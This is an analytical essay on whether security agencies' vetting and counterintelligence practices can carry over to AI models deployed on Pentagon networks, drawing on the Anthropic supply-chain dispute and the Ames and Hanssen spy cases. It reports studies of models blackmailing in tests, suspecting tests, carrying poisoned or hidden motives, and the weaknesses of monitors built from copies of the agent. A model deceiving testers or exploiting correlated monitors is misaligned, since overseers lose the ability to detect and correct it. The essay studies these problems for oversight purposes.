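Those agreements date from 1 May. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that are to deploy their technology on networks carrying secret and more sensitive data, "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic, then in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models, was not among them. Two months later, in her office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the department's safeguards against misuse and how little it had told Congress and the public about its use of the tools.

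The best-documented adoption is on GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025. The Pentagon reported 1.3 million users by 1 May, and the digital and AI office reported more than 1.6 million by late June. On 22 September James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, put the figure at 1.7 million out of a workforce of three million, and said about half a million people seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* that all the armed services have made it their preferred AI platform for general use. They include the Space Force, which paused such tools in 2023, and the Army, which blocked the Air Force laboratory's chatbot in 2025.

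Some of the claims about GenAI.mil conflict. In June Michael said that a million and a half people were using AI "every day", three times Mazol's later estimate of regular users. Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham reported more than two million users in one week, which exceeds Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the platform. The officials may have been counting different things or using older data. Mazol and Michael also compared their totals with a starting point of about 80,000 users, although the Air Force laboratory's chatbot alone eventually had many times that. By Mazol's numbers, the most detailed, more than half of the workforce has tried the platform and about one in six relies on it.

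Staff have also built agents on the platform. In April a senior official put the number at 100,000, and by 1 May the department wrote of "hundreds of thousands". Neither figure shows how many are still in use or what they may do without human approval. GenAI.mil serves a network for sensitive but unclassified information, so the totals are weak evidence about trusting AI with classified information. Mazol said the department would extend the most advanced models to its secret and top secret networks and into special access programs.

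Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, set out the agency's plan for AI "co-workers" on 9 April. They will be built into the software analysts already use, where they will sort incoming material, flag trends, check drafts against the agency's standards and help write key judgements, the conclusions senior readers see first. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and produced its first AI-generated intelligence report. Ellis said that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents and the agency will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

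Ellis promised that the co-worker "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That restrains trust, since a person still decides. But an analyst who edits a machine's draft starts with the claim and wording already set by the machine, which is the kind of influence Graves warned about.

### How a mandate weakens caution

Suppose a Pentagon office wants to put a new model on its network, but a security officer there thinks it needs two more months of testing. The strategy would affect how the officer's concern is handled in several ways.

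Before a system is fielded, a senior official normally has to sign an authorisation to operate, which formally accepts the security risk of running it. Hegseth asked for rapid "reciprocity" between offices, meaning that one office accepts an authorisation that another has already granted. The official who signs may then be relying on a review that colleagues elsewhere carried out for a different task. The Navy's July strategy will also "push risk determinations to the lowest level", according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). An official close to the work may understand the system better than an admiral would, but sees only one unit's share of the risk and has less standing to refuse a superior.

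The department's metrics are another source of pressure to field AI quickly. Hegseth ordered measures of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and effect on missions, and future funding is to depend mainly on usage and mission effect. The strategy includes no measure of errors caught, permissions withdrawn or models rejected. The monthly report would show the two months of testing as a delay and might omit what the tests found. Usage counts put some pressure on ordinary staff too. In December 2025, a poster in the Pentagon told employees that they were "highly encouraged" to use GenAI.mil, though DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) found the reception mixed.

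The way blame falls also favours quick approval. A delay has a date and a responsible office, and the Deputy Secretary hears about it within weeks. Harm from a bad model may take years to surface, if anyone traces it at all. An official who holds out is blamed alone for the delay, while one who approves quickly shares the blame for a later failure with the supplier, the office that granted the first authorisation and the leaders who ordered speed.

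For AI models, Hegseth has moved the burden of proof to the person with the doubt, whereas American adjudicators vetting a person resolve doubts in favour of national security, which in practice means denying the clearance. The applicant suffers from the delay and the agency has little reason to hurry, although the use of interim decisions shows that staffing needs can weaken this caution too.

This account is an inference from the incentives in the orders, and they leave some protections in place. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute. The digital and AI office can direct the release of data only to cleared users with a valid purpose, in line with security guidelines. The security officer in the example would therefore have a strong case if the model's use broke a law or a classification rule. An officer who merely thought the model was behaving strangely would have a much weaker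 case, and the hopeful argument depends on that kind of suspicion.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has a different worry about the spread of AI. "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me," he said in September, explaining that he mainly feared running out of computing capacity. He wants the department to cut costs by matching the size of each model to its task. A shortage of computing power could slow deployment where distrust has not, but it would favour small, cheap models over large ones whether or not they were trustworthy.

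### The reply that the orders require control

Defenders of the mandate can answer that Trump ordered control as well as speed. The assurance clause has the same standing in the White House memorandum as the adoption clause, so an official who wants to hold back an uncontrollable model can cite the President's words. Trump also ordered research into reliability and control, baseline security practices for AI and standard testing methods. Graves wanted an AI counterintelligence officer to do much the same work, monitoring a system and correcting it when it goes wrong. Such restraints on trust need not slow deployment, so an agency could obey both clauses.

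Fielding a system also helps find its faults. Hegseth wants operators to try tools and report back within days, and for many uses this should work better than a long review. A clerk soon notices when a search tool returns the wrong regulation. The method is weakest in intelligence analysis, where a user may never learn which report the model missed.

Agencies do not yet know how to show that a model meets the standard. Even IARPA's researchers could not be certain that a model was clean. If officials read "steerable" strictly, few current models would qualify. The Pentagon still plans to spread such models to its most secret networks, which suggests that it reads the word more loosely and will pass a model that performs well in tests and can be switched off.

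The assurance clause is most specific about suppliers. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The CIA's Ellis expressed the same concern in April when he said that the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI. An unannounced change to a model is a security risk, and the clause gives agencies a reason to watch for it. But the clause does not address models that misbehave without any interference from their suppliers.

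## The objection that security agencies distrust the wrong things

Memorandum 11 gives agencies strong reasons to watch the companies that supply AI, but much weaker reasons to watch for a model that misbehaves on its own. One objection to the hope that counterintelligence culture will restrain trust in AI is that this culture causes the imbalance. Counterintelligence officers learn to look for a person with a motive, such as money or resentment, and for a foreign service that recruited them. A misaligned model may have neither. A habitually suspicious agency could therefore scrutinize a supplier's politics or a developer's nationality and still not question the reports its model drafts.

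If the objection is right, it would weaken the hopeful argument more than an adoption mandate does. A mandate can overrule a security officer who doubts a model, but the objection implies that few officers will have that doubt.

### Rules written for people

Pistillo and colleagues illustrate insider risk with six people. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow, and Ana Montes, a senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Havana. Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave secrets to the press. Harold Martin, another contractor, kept classified files at home and in his car. Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, denied the city control over parts of its network. Only two of the six worked for a foreign government, so security offices can see threats other than foreign agents. But all six were people, with finances, friendships and grievances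 that an investigator could look into.

The rules reflect cases like these, since most refer to "a person" or, as in a 2021 Pentagon rule, to "personnel". Pistillo and colleagues call the result a coverage gap. The gap probably matters in practice, because an insider-threat office gets its staff, legal authority and access to records to investigate whoever the rules cover. If an AI agent copied a secret file to the wrong place, the office could investigate the analyst using the agent, but engineers would more likely handle the agent's own behaviour as a fault to repair.

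The gap is only partial, because the 2012 definition already covers unwitting harm and an agency can open a damage assessment no matter who or what let the secrets out. Replacing "person" with "entity" would close much of the remaining gap. But new wording would help little if the officers applying it still thought first of a human culprit.

President Trump's memorandum reflects the same thinking. The only specific danger in its assurance clause is a "commercial entity or adversary" that could interfere with a system. Another clause offers AI companies help protecting their models from theft, including help vetting their personnel. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly depart from its policies, but it has no equivalent clause for a model that repeatedly does so.

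### The question after the Venezuela raid

The best-documented case of a security department distrusting an AI model is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to have a model cleared for classified Pentagon work, and in the summer of 2025 it signed a contract worth up to $200 million. Military staff used Claude mostly through software from the defence company Palantir. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Claude worked in tightly controlled parts of the network and had no connection to weapons. The Pentagon was therefore already limiting its trust in Claude before the dispute began.

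In early January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, in an operation that used Claude. *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) reports a senior administration official's claim that an Anthropic executive then asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been involved. The official said the Anthropic executive asked in a way that implied disapproval, because people had been shot. Anthropic denied this, and its spokesperson said the company had not discussed Claude's use in particular operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners beyond routine technical matters. Both sides seem to accept that some exchange with Palantir took place, but they disagree about what it meant.

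Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, became worried about relying on Claude, then the only AI model authorised for classified settings. "What if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened," he recalled thinking, with troops at risk in the next fight. He took the worry to Secretary Hegseth and described the leadership's reaction as a "whoa moment" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

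Negotiations over Claude's terms of use were already going badly. Pentagon officials said that Anthropic first presented 25 pages of restrictions, which months of talks reduced to two: no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful purposes". According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, an August New York Times report carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, Hegseth pointed out that Raytheon makes missiles but does not tell the military how to use them. An official told Axios that the two restrictions left a large grey area, and that the Pentagon could not work with a model that might unexpectedly block a task.

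On 27 February, about eight weeks after the raid, Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" and declared that no military contractor could do any business with it, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The formal notice in early March was narrower, and Anthropic read it as applying only to the use of Claude directly in military contracts.

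### What officials said they feared

Over the following weeks, Michael and the department's lawyers described several dangers, some of which had more to do with the model than others.

The first was refusal. Michael said in a podcast, reported by The Republic, that he needed a steady partner for work on autonomous weapons, one "who's not going to wig out in the middle". He was talking about the company, but troops would not be able to rely on a model that declined a task in battle either.

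Michael also feared sabotage, saying that a rogue developer could "poison the model" by training it to hallucinate on purpose or to ignore instructions. This is an ordinary counterintelligence fear of a traitor on the supplier's staff, and IARPA's researchers had studied much the same attack since 2020. The government's lawyers treated the company itself as the threat. In a March court filing, described in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, they argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour before or during a military operation.

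Anthropic replied in April that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the company cannot see how staff use it, has no technical means of controlling it and has no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). It added that the Pentagon can test models before deployment. This is a good answer to the fear of a remote shutdown but a weaker one to the fear of poisoning, because a poisoned model would already contain the flaw when deployed, and IARPA's work suggests that testing could not rule the flaw out.

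The last complaint was about the model's values. Anthropic trains Claude on what it calls a constitution, a document setting out the ethics and priorities it wants the model to have. Michael told CNBC that this gave Claude a "different policy preference" which would "pollute" the supply chain. According to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*, he said soldiers could end up with ineffective weapons and body armour. For that to happen, Claude would have to skew the work of engineers relying on it, perhaps without their noticing. Of everything the department said, this is closest to Graves's worry about a model that shapes what an institution believes.

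But Michael made the remark after the designation, and The Decoder's account of the interview includes no example of Claude skewing anything. The Decoder took his words as proof that the department's motive was ideological, though Michael said the measure was "not meant to be punitive".

In its lawsuit, reproduced in *anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, Anthropic says the government retaliated against it for expressing its principles on safe AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and gave the company no part in operational decisions, according to O'Brien and Toropin (2026) in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*. If retaliation was the only motive, we can learn little from the episode about how security agencies come to distrust a model. But Michael's alarm about depending on a single supplier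 seems genuine, and it would have made sense whatever he thought of Anthropic's opinions.

### A banned company whose models stayed in use

The department told Anthropic that the designation took effect immediately. The war with Iran began at about the same time, and the military kept using Claude, which helped it identify potential targets quickly. Trump had allowed six months for the phase-out. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

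The department's dependence on Claude explains much of this. The official who spoke to Axios had conceded in February that the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses, and commanders at war could hardly drop a tool before they had another. Even so, the department treated Claude differently from a cleared officer of doubtful loyalty, since an agency that thought an analyst might sabotage an operation would take the analyst off it that day.

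In the spring Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting holes in software. "Panic set in" at the Pentagon, a former official told the New York Times, because the department had just barred itself from using what might be a powerful new cyberweapon. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, got permission to use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. Officials said the agency was testing the military's own defences and looking for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. One recently departed official said that stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament". Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it's giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers* reports that Michael, asked why the Pentagon was evaluating a tool from a company it called a security risk, said Mythos was "a different product in some ways"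 and probably different from the company.

His answer is hard to reconcile with the fear of a poisoned model. If a rogue developer at Anthropic could corrupt Claude, the same person could presumably corrupt Mythos, and a model that searches for holes in the military's defences is a far more valuable target than one that summarises reports. "Experimental" may mean that the NSA confined Mythos carefully, in which case the agency deployed the model while limiting its trust in it. The memorandum Trump signed in June allows for this by letting agencies grant waivers of up to a year for companies they would otherwise drop, for reasons that include testing and other mission-critical uses.

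In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest defense contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their software for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to "stand by" and remove nothing for now. A Pentagon official said the new guidance was temporary but the mandate to remove Anthropic was absolute. The Air Force warned that it might change its instructions again depending on the litigation.

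The military did switch its own systems to other models, though officials gave different figures for how far the change had gone. The New York Times reported in August that close to 100 per cent of the military systems that had used the classified version of Claude had switched. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved, and that Maven, the Palantir system that helps to analyse intelligence and suggest targets, had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. In early October, more than a month after Trump's six-month deadline had passed, the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

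The designation still stands. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the court upheld it on 25 September. In August, officials were still describing the NSA's work with Mythos as under way. When asked in May whether Anthropic could do anything to regain favour, Michael replied, "not at the Department of War".

### Fearing refusal and fearing misalignment

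Much of this case supports the hopeful argument. Within about two months of a worrying question, a security department banned a model, and one of its stated reasons was the values the model had acquired in training. Michael spoke of Claude much as a security officer might speak of a colleague with divided loyalties, which is the attitude the argument needs staff to adopt. The department then removed a model its staff relied on, in wartime and despite some drawbacks, while under orders to adopt AI faster. So a security agency can withdraw a model when its leaders want to.

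But the leaders wanted a model that would not refuse. A refusal in mid-operation can harm the user, as a misaligned act can, and the Pentagon counts it as unwanted behaviour. Officials were right to worry about it, because a targeting tool that stops working in battle can get people killed. But the operator knows at once when a model refuses, the developer usually meant it to refuse in such cases, and the two can argue over the terms. If a model quietly leaves a report out of a briefing, the operator gets no such sign, and the developer may be just as surprised.

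The department's plan to use several suppliers addresses refusals much better than hidden misbehaviour. Michael wanted them on identical terms, so that if one model failed another could take over. That is sensible protection against a shutdown or a guardrail that blocks work, but it doesn't show whether any of the models is misleading its users, and it gives the department more models to check. By February OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift, for their Pentagon work, the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment of 2025, models from those three companies had behaved about as badly as Claude. Later models may be better, but an official worried mainly about misalignment would have had little reason to expect that changing suppliers would fix it.

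Officials also judged the replacements by speed and user preference. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster. An official proudly told the New York Times that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Four days leaves little time to look for hidden triggers or subtle bias, but the department had settled its doubts about the supplier and had few about the model.

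Kahn sees another drawback to the switch. People who have used a model for months learn where it tends to go wrong. She expects that for a while they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones, and they may trust the new model too much. Removing Claude because of doubts about Anthropic may therefore have made staff temporarily worse at questioning AI output.

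The Pentagon may have objected to more than Anthropic's written limits. Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks. After a public backlash, OpenAI added surveillance limits like those Anthropic had wanted, and the Pentagon kept it as a supplier. Officials may have trusted OpenAI more, since they had called Anthropic the most "ideological" of the laboratories and suspected it of second-guessing a raid.

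A judge, Gregory Katsas, came closest to describing misalignment. At a May hearing on Anthropic's challenge, he said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description would fit every large language model on the Pentagon's networks, including those that replaced Claude.

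The department's technology chief and its Secretary raised the alarm, and public accounts give no leading part to its counterintelligence or insider-threat staff. Some career security professionals opposed the decision. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, joined retired Army, Navy and Air Force leaders in a letter that called the designation a "category error", because such powers were created to stop infiltration by foreign adversaries. Their objection may well be sound as policy, but it also fits the complaint that security professionals look for foreign involvement.

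The distrust did not spread to AI in general either. At the September conference where Michael gave his figures, one official told Vincent that staff must run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another, who pays for Claude at home, said that 20 minutes with it achieves as much as four hours on government systems.

If officials had believed that Claude's values were corrupting military work, the obvious counterintelligence response would have been to order a damage assessment of the reports and plans Claude had helped write since late 2024. In the public accounts of the dispute, officials talk instead about how much of the work has moved to another supplier.

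## Whether methods for vetting people work on AI models

As far as public accounts show, the Pentagon replaced Claude without examining it as it would examine an officer under suspicion. It might not have learned much from its usual methods anyway. The second premise of the hopeful argument, that checked trust carries over from people to models, also requires methods that work on a model. Security offices developed their methods for people, who have pasts, debts, friends and a fear of prison.

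Eight measures do most of the work, and each depends on something in a person that a model may lack.

| Measure | What it relies on in a person | Closest equivalent for a model | How well the match holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background investigation | A life history that other people can confirm | Records of how the developer trained and tested it | Poor on history, better on trials, which testers can repeat thousands of times |
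| Adjudication against fixed guidelines | Past conduct as a sign of character | A written list of disqualifying behaviours | Good for rules on handling secrets, useless for rules on drink or debt |
| Continuous vetting | Gradual change that leaves traces, such as arrests | Fresh tests after each change of version, tools or task | An update can change a model overnight, but the agency can know the date |
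| Activity monitoring | Records of use, and a sense of what is normal | Logs of every file, tool and message | Fuller records, but little idea of what is normal |
| Interview and polygraph | Memory, and bodily reactions to questions | Questioning the model and inspecting its internal activity | Answers are weak evidence, but inspection has no human equivalent |
| Two-person rule | Two people who are unlikely to fail together | A second model, or a human checker | Fails if both are copies of one model |
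| Deterrence by punishment | Fear of prison and disgrace | Retraining or withdrawal | A model fears no prison, but developers can alter its conduct directly |
| Damage assessment | Access records and the offender's own account | Logs and a preserved copy of the model | Often better, if the agency kept both |

Vetting methods that depend on biography or motive lose most of their effectiveness with AI models, while those that depend on records of conduct remain effective and sometimes work better. AI researchers have independently arrived at a sequence of checks similar to the one used in security work. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, in which the British government's AI Security Institute summarises its own report, divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. These stages correspond to vetting, activity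 monitoring and damage assessment.

### Two spies and the checks that missed them

These measures have missed some spies. Hanssen spied for Moscow, with long breaks, from November 1979 until the FBI arrested him in February 2001. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom the Soviets executed. In his 25 years at the FBI, it never gave him a polygraph or required him to disclose his finances, and it reinvestigated his background only once.

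The inspectors concluded that the FBI's security programme had been "based on trust", whereas other American intelligence agencies required regular polygraphs and financial disclosure. This also bears on the first premise, because until 2001 the country's lead agency for catching spies lacked the habit of checking the people it trusted, which the hopeful argument attributes to such agencies. The bureau changed slowly even after a scandal this large. Fox News' *FBI Still Vulnerable to Moles 6 Years After Robert Hanssen Arrest* reports that a later inspection found the bureau had still not fully adopted measures for tracking suspicious behaviour by its own staff.

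The CIA used polygraphs and reinvestigations, and Ames got through both. He began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985. In a routine polygraph in May 1986, he reacted to a question about approaches from foreign services, but the examiner accepted his explanation and passed him. FBI specialists who reread the charts in 1993 saw signs of deception that nobody had resolved. In another polygraph in April 1991, he reacted to a question about foreign contacts, and a second examiner passed him four days later. A background investigation had collected colleagues' remarks about his spending and his carelessness with secrets, but its results reached the security office on the day of the first session, and the examiners never saw them. Passing the polygraph made the CIA's investigators less suspicious of him, and that autumn they put their inquiry on hold.

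The polygraph missed Ames and weakened the suspicion that other evidence had raised. An agency that gives an AI model a weak test could likewise miss a problem and discount other evidence of it.

Investigators eventually focused on Ames because of his money. He had paid $540,000 in cash for a house in 1989, although his CIA take-home pay from 1985 through 1993 totaled about $336,000. A colleague reported his new wealth in November 1989, but in January the investigator on the case left for a two-month training course and nobody took over. The FBI arrested Ames in February 1994. But Hanssen did not spend conspicuously. The FBI pursued an innocent CIA officer in his place for years and turned to Hanssen only when a Russian source supplied evidence against him.

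Neither of these routes would lead investigators to a misaligned model. Both spies had a foreign paymaster, who left behind bank deposits in one case and a file in Moscow in the other. A model that misbehaves because of how its developer trained it has no paymaster. If a foreign service had sabotaged the model, a defector might one day reveal it, so traditional counterintelligence would still be useful against that danger.

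Two famous failures are not enough to judge how well the measures work, because nobody knows how many would-be spies the measures kept out or deterred. Martin and Mercer observed in their RUSI commentary that many of these practices have little solid evidence behind them.

### Vetting something without a past

Background investigators use a person's past as a guide to their future. Hanssen's past looked reassuring when he applied to the FBI. He was a police officer with a business degree and an accountant's qualification, and the investigators found nothing to suggest that he would become a spy. His only reinvestigation was in 1996, twenty years after he joined. The reinvestigators did not have his personnel file, security file or credit reports. They mainly interviewed references Hanssen had supplied, and did not interview Hanssen himself.

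A model's closest equivalent to a personal history is its training, and the developer holds the records. An agency that buys a commercial model gets most of its information about the model's origins from the supplier. Good conduct by an earlier version is weak evidence that a new one will behave well.

Testing can make up for some of this. An agency can put a model through a thousand simulated crises in an afternoon, which it could never do with a job applicant. If a model behaves well in each of 3,000 independent trials, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate in situations of that kind is below 0.1 per cent. No clearance investigation can produce a comparable figure. The figure applies to real work only if the trials resemble that work and the model behaves there as it did in the trials. Half a million people use GenAI.mil nearly every day, so even a failure rate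 of 0.1 per cent would mean about 500 failures a day if each person made a single request.

After the investigation, adjudicators consider 13 areas of a person's life, from allegiance and foreign ties to alcohol and finances. They follow the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which the Director of National Intelligence issued for the whole government as Security Executive Agent. They judge the "whole person", weighing how serious and recent any misconduct was, the person's age at the time, their motive and whether they have changed. The guidelines on handling protected information and using information technology cover conduct that a model can also show, but those on alcohol, drugs, sexual behaviour and finances have no counterpart for models.

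Pistillo and colleagues want the government to adapt this system to AI models, and two of its features would suit that purpose. First, according to the guidelines, there is "no positive test for allegiance", only signs that count against it. Testers have the same difficulty with alignment, because blackmail in a trial is definite evidence against a model, but a model that doesn't blackmail anyone may simply not have met a situation that would lead it to. Second, the guidelines allow an adjudicator to recommend access despite a serious concern if precautions can manage the specific risk. For a model, the obvious precaution is to limit what it can reach, for instance by confining it to a single compartment.

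In vetting people, doubt counts against the applicant. Applied literally to AI, this rule would keep every current model off classified networks, because nobody can remove the doubt. An agency that wanted to use models would have to soften the rule or grant exceptions, and if every model got an exception, the rule would no longer be a safeguard.

Misjudging an applicant gives an agency one bad officer, but misjudging a model also puts the same fault at every desk where that model runs. Because one decision covers all those desks, the agency can justify studying a model far more closely than any one applicant.

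Continuous vetting suits people who change gradually and leave traces in court or bank records. It would have had plenty to flag in Ames's finances.

A model does not drift into debt as a person might, and its weights do not change if left alone. But a supplier can replace it overnight with a version that behaves differently, and the agency itself can change its behaviour by connecting it to new tools or giving it new instructions. Checks every few years would miss nearly all of these changes. An agency rarely knows when a person's loyalty changed, but if it controls its own model updates, it knows exactly when to test again and can run the old and new versions through identical trials. Hegseth's 30-day target leaves little time for this testing.

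### Watching and questioning

Activity monitoring requires records of what people do and someone to read them. The FBI's case-file system could produce an audit trail, but the bureau checked it only after an allegation of wrongdoing. During his last period of spying, Hanssen ran thousands of searches for files he had no need to see, including searches for his own name and address. He would have struggled to explain those, and the inspectors thought an audit would have marked him as someone to investigate.

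An AI agent's activity should be easier to log than an FBI agent's, because the AI works through software and an agency can record every file it opens, tool it uses and message it sends. A person can memorise a document and repeat it in conversation, which no log will capture. However, a log is useful only to someone who knows what ordinary behaviour looks like. An analyst who opened thousands of files in an hour would attract attention, but an AI agent may open that many on every routine task. Martin and Mercer note that practitioners already struggle to identify valid warning signs in people, and that it is even harder to know what to look for in AI. A log may also show that an AI agent opened a report and left it out of a briefing, but it will not show why.

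Nobody could read such logs unaided. Developers now commonly use another language model to review an agent's actions, written reasoning or both, and block harmful steps. Many of these techniques are new, and UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found from the institute's own tests that many properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

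Of the vetting methods, interviews and polygraphs work worst on AI models if an agency copies them directly. A polygraph records bodily reactions such as pulse and breathing, and a model has no body. A model's answers to an interviewer come from the same system whose reliability is in doubt. People can also put on an act for an interviewer or a polygraph, and Graves sees the same weakness in a model's written reasoning.

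The American guidelines bar officials from taking adverse action solely because of an examiner's reading of polygraph charts. After Ames's arrest, senior FBI managers rejected random polygraphs for staff, largely because they feared accusing honest people. A false alarm about a model does much less harm. An agency can suspend the model for a week without ruining anybody's career, so it can act on weaker evidence than it would need against an officer.

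Unlike an interrogator questioning a person, a tester can also copy a model, restore it to exactly the same state and ask it the same question a thousand times with small changes in wording. No session affects the next unless the tester carries something over. The tester can then count inconsistencies that a human subject might explain away.

### Reading a model's internal activity

The best reason to think vetting could work better on models than on people is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Graves stresses that an institution can watch an officer's behaviour and check his bank account but cannot see into his mind, whereas researchers can examine a model's weights and partly translate its internal activity. She argues that this raises the standard for the agencies, because an agency that could have looked inside a model and chose not to will have trouble defending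 that choice later.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the translation technique she has in mind. A language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces words again. The activations carry whatever the model is working with at that moment, but people cannot read them.

Anthropic's researchers start with three copies of the same model. They leave one copy, the target, unchanged and take activations from it. They train the second to turn an activation into a written explanation, and the third to turn the explanation back into an activation. Training rewards explanations that let the third copy closely rebuild the original activation, because a close match means the explanation must have preserved much of what the activation contained. The researchers use this indirect score because nobody knows what an activation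 "really" means, so nobody can mark an explanation as right or wrong.

Anthropic applied the method to safety tests, including the blackmail experiment. In runs where Claude neither blackmailed anyone nor mentioned being in a test, the explanations included remarks such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the explanations showed signs that it suspected a test 16 per cent of the time, although it never wrote this down. On a standard set of programming problems, the figure was 26 per cent. In real conversations that users had agreed to share, it was under 1 per cent.

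These figures matter for repeated trials because 3,000 clean trials are weaker evidence than they seem if the model can sometimes tell a trial from real work. A model may suspect a test without behaving differently because of it, so the figures do not show that Claude would have misbehaved if it had not suspected one. But testers can use them to find out which trials are least convincing, and the CIA had no similar way to check Ames's polygraphs.

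Anthropic also tried the method in a mock investigation. Researchers deliberately trained a version of an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors then had to find the motive. Without access to the training data that had caused the problem, they succeeded between 12 and 15 per cent of the time with the new method, compared with less than 3 per cent with other tools. That is a large improvement, but the auditors still missed the motive in at least 85 per cent of attempts, even though the model certainly had one.

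The explanations can also be false. One described a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Such mistakes are easy to catch by checking the transcript, but a false account of the model's reasoning is much harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and seeks confirmation by other methods before it fully trusts a finding. A security agency could reasonably apply its polygraph rule and refuse to condemn or clear a model on this evidence alone.

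The method is also limited by the computation it requires. It generates hundreds of tokens, or fragments of words, for each activation it translates, so it suits occasional examinations but is impractical for reading long transcripts in full or for large-scale monitoring. The examiner also needs access to the model's internals, which companies selling closed models usually don't share. An agency can apply the method itself to some openly available models, for which Anthropic has released code and trained translators. For other models, it has to rely on the company to examine its own model.

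### Two officers and two copies

The two-person rule, one of the simplest security measures, requires two authorised people to be present and agree before a sensitive act, such as handling a nuclear weapon. Neither needs to be especially trustworthy, because two people seldom go wrong at the same moment and in the same way.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of two officers has a 1 per cent chance of betraying a task, and that these chances are independent. The chance that both betray it is then 1 in 10,000.

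Suppose two copies of one model replace the officers, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the model has a flaw that makes it fail at this task. If one copy has the flaw, so does the other, and both may fail in 1 per cent of cases. That is a hundred times as often as with the officers, and the second copy adds no protection.

The chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails when the first has. The second figure is 1 per cent for the officers and 100 per cent for the copies. Two models from different companies would fall in between. If the second failed in 20 per cent of the cases where the first did, both would fail in 0.2 per cent of cases, which is a fifth of the rate for two copies but 20 times the rate for two independent officers. The similar behaviour of rival companies' models in Anthropic's blackmail experiment is a reason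 to doubt that a model from a second supplier would be close to independent of the first.

The example exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Real officers are not fully independent, since friends can collude and one can recruit the other. Two copies of a model do not always give the same answer, and a copy instructed to look for errors may catch some that the first made. Still, the example shows why an agency should ask what kind of model is monitoring its agents. If the monitor is a copy of the agent or a closely related model, the agency may formally follow a two-person rule but get little more protection than one person would provide.

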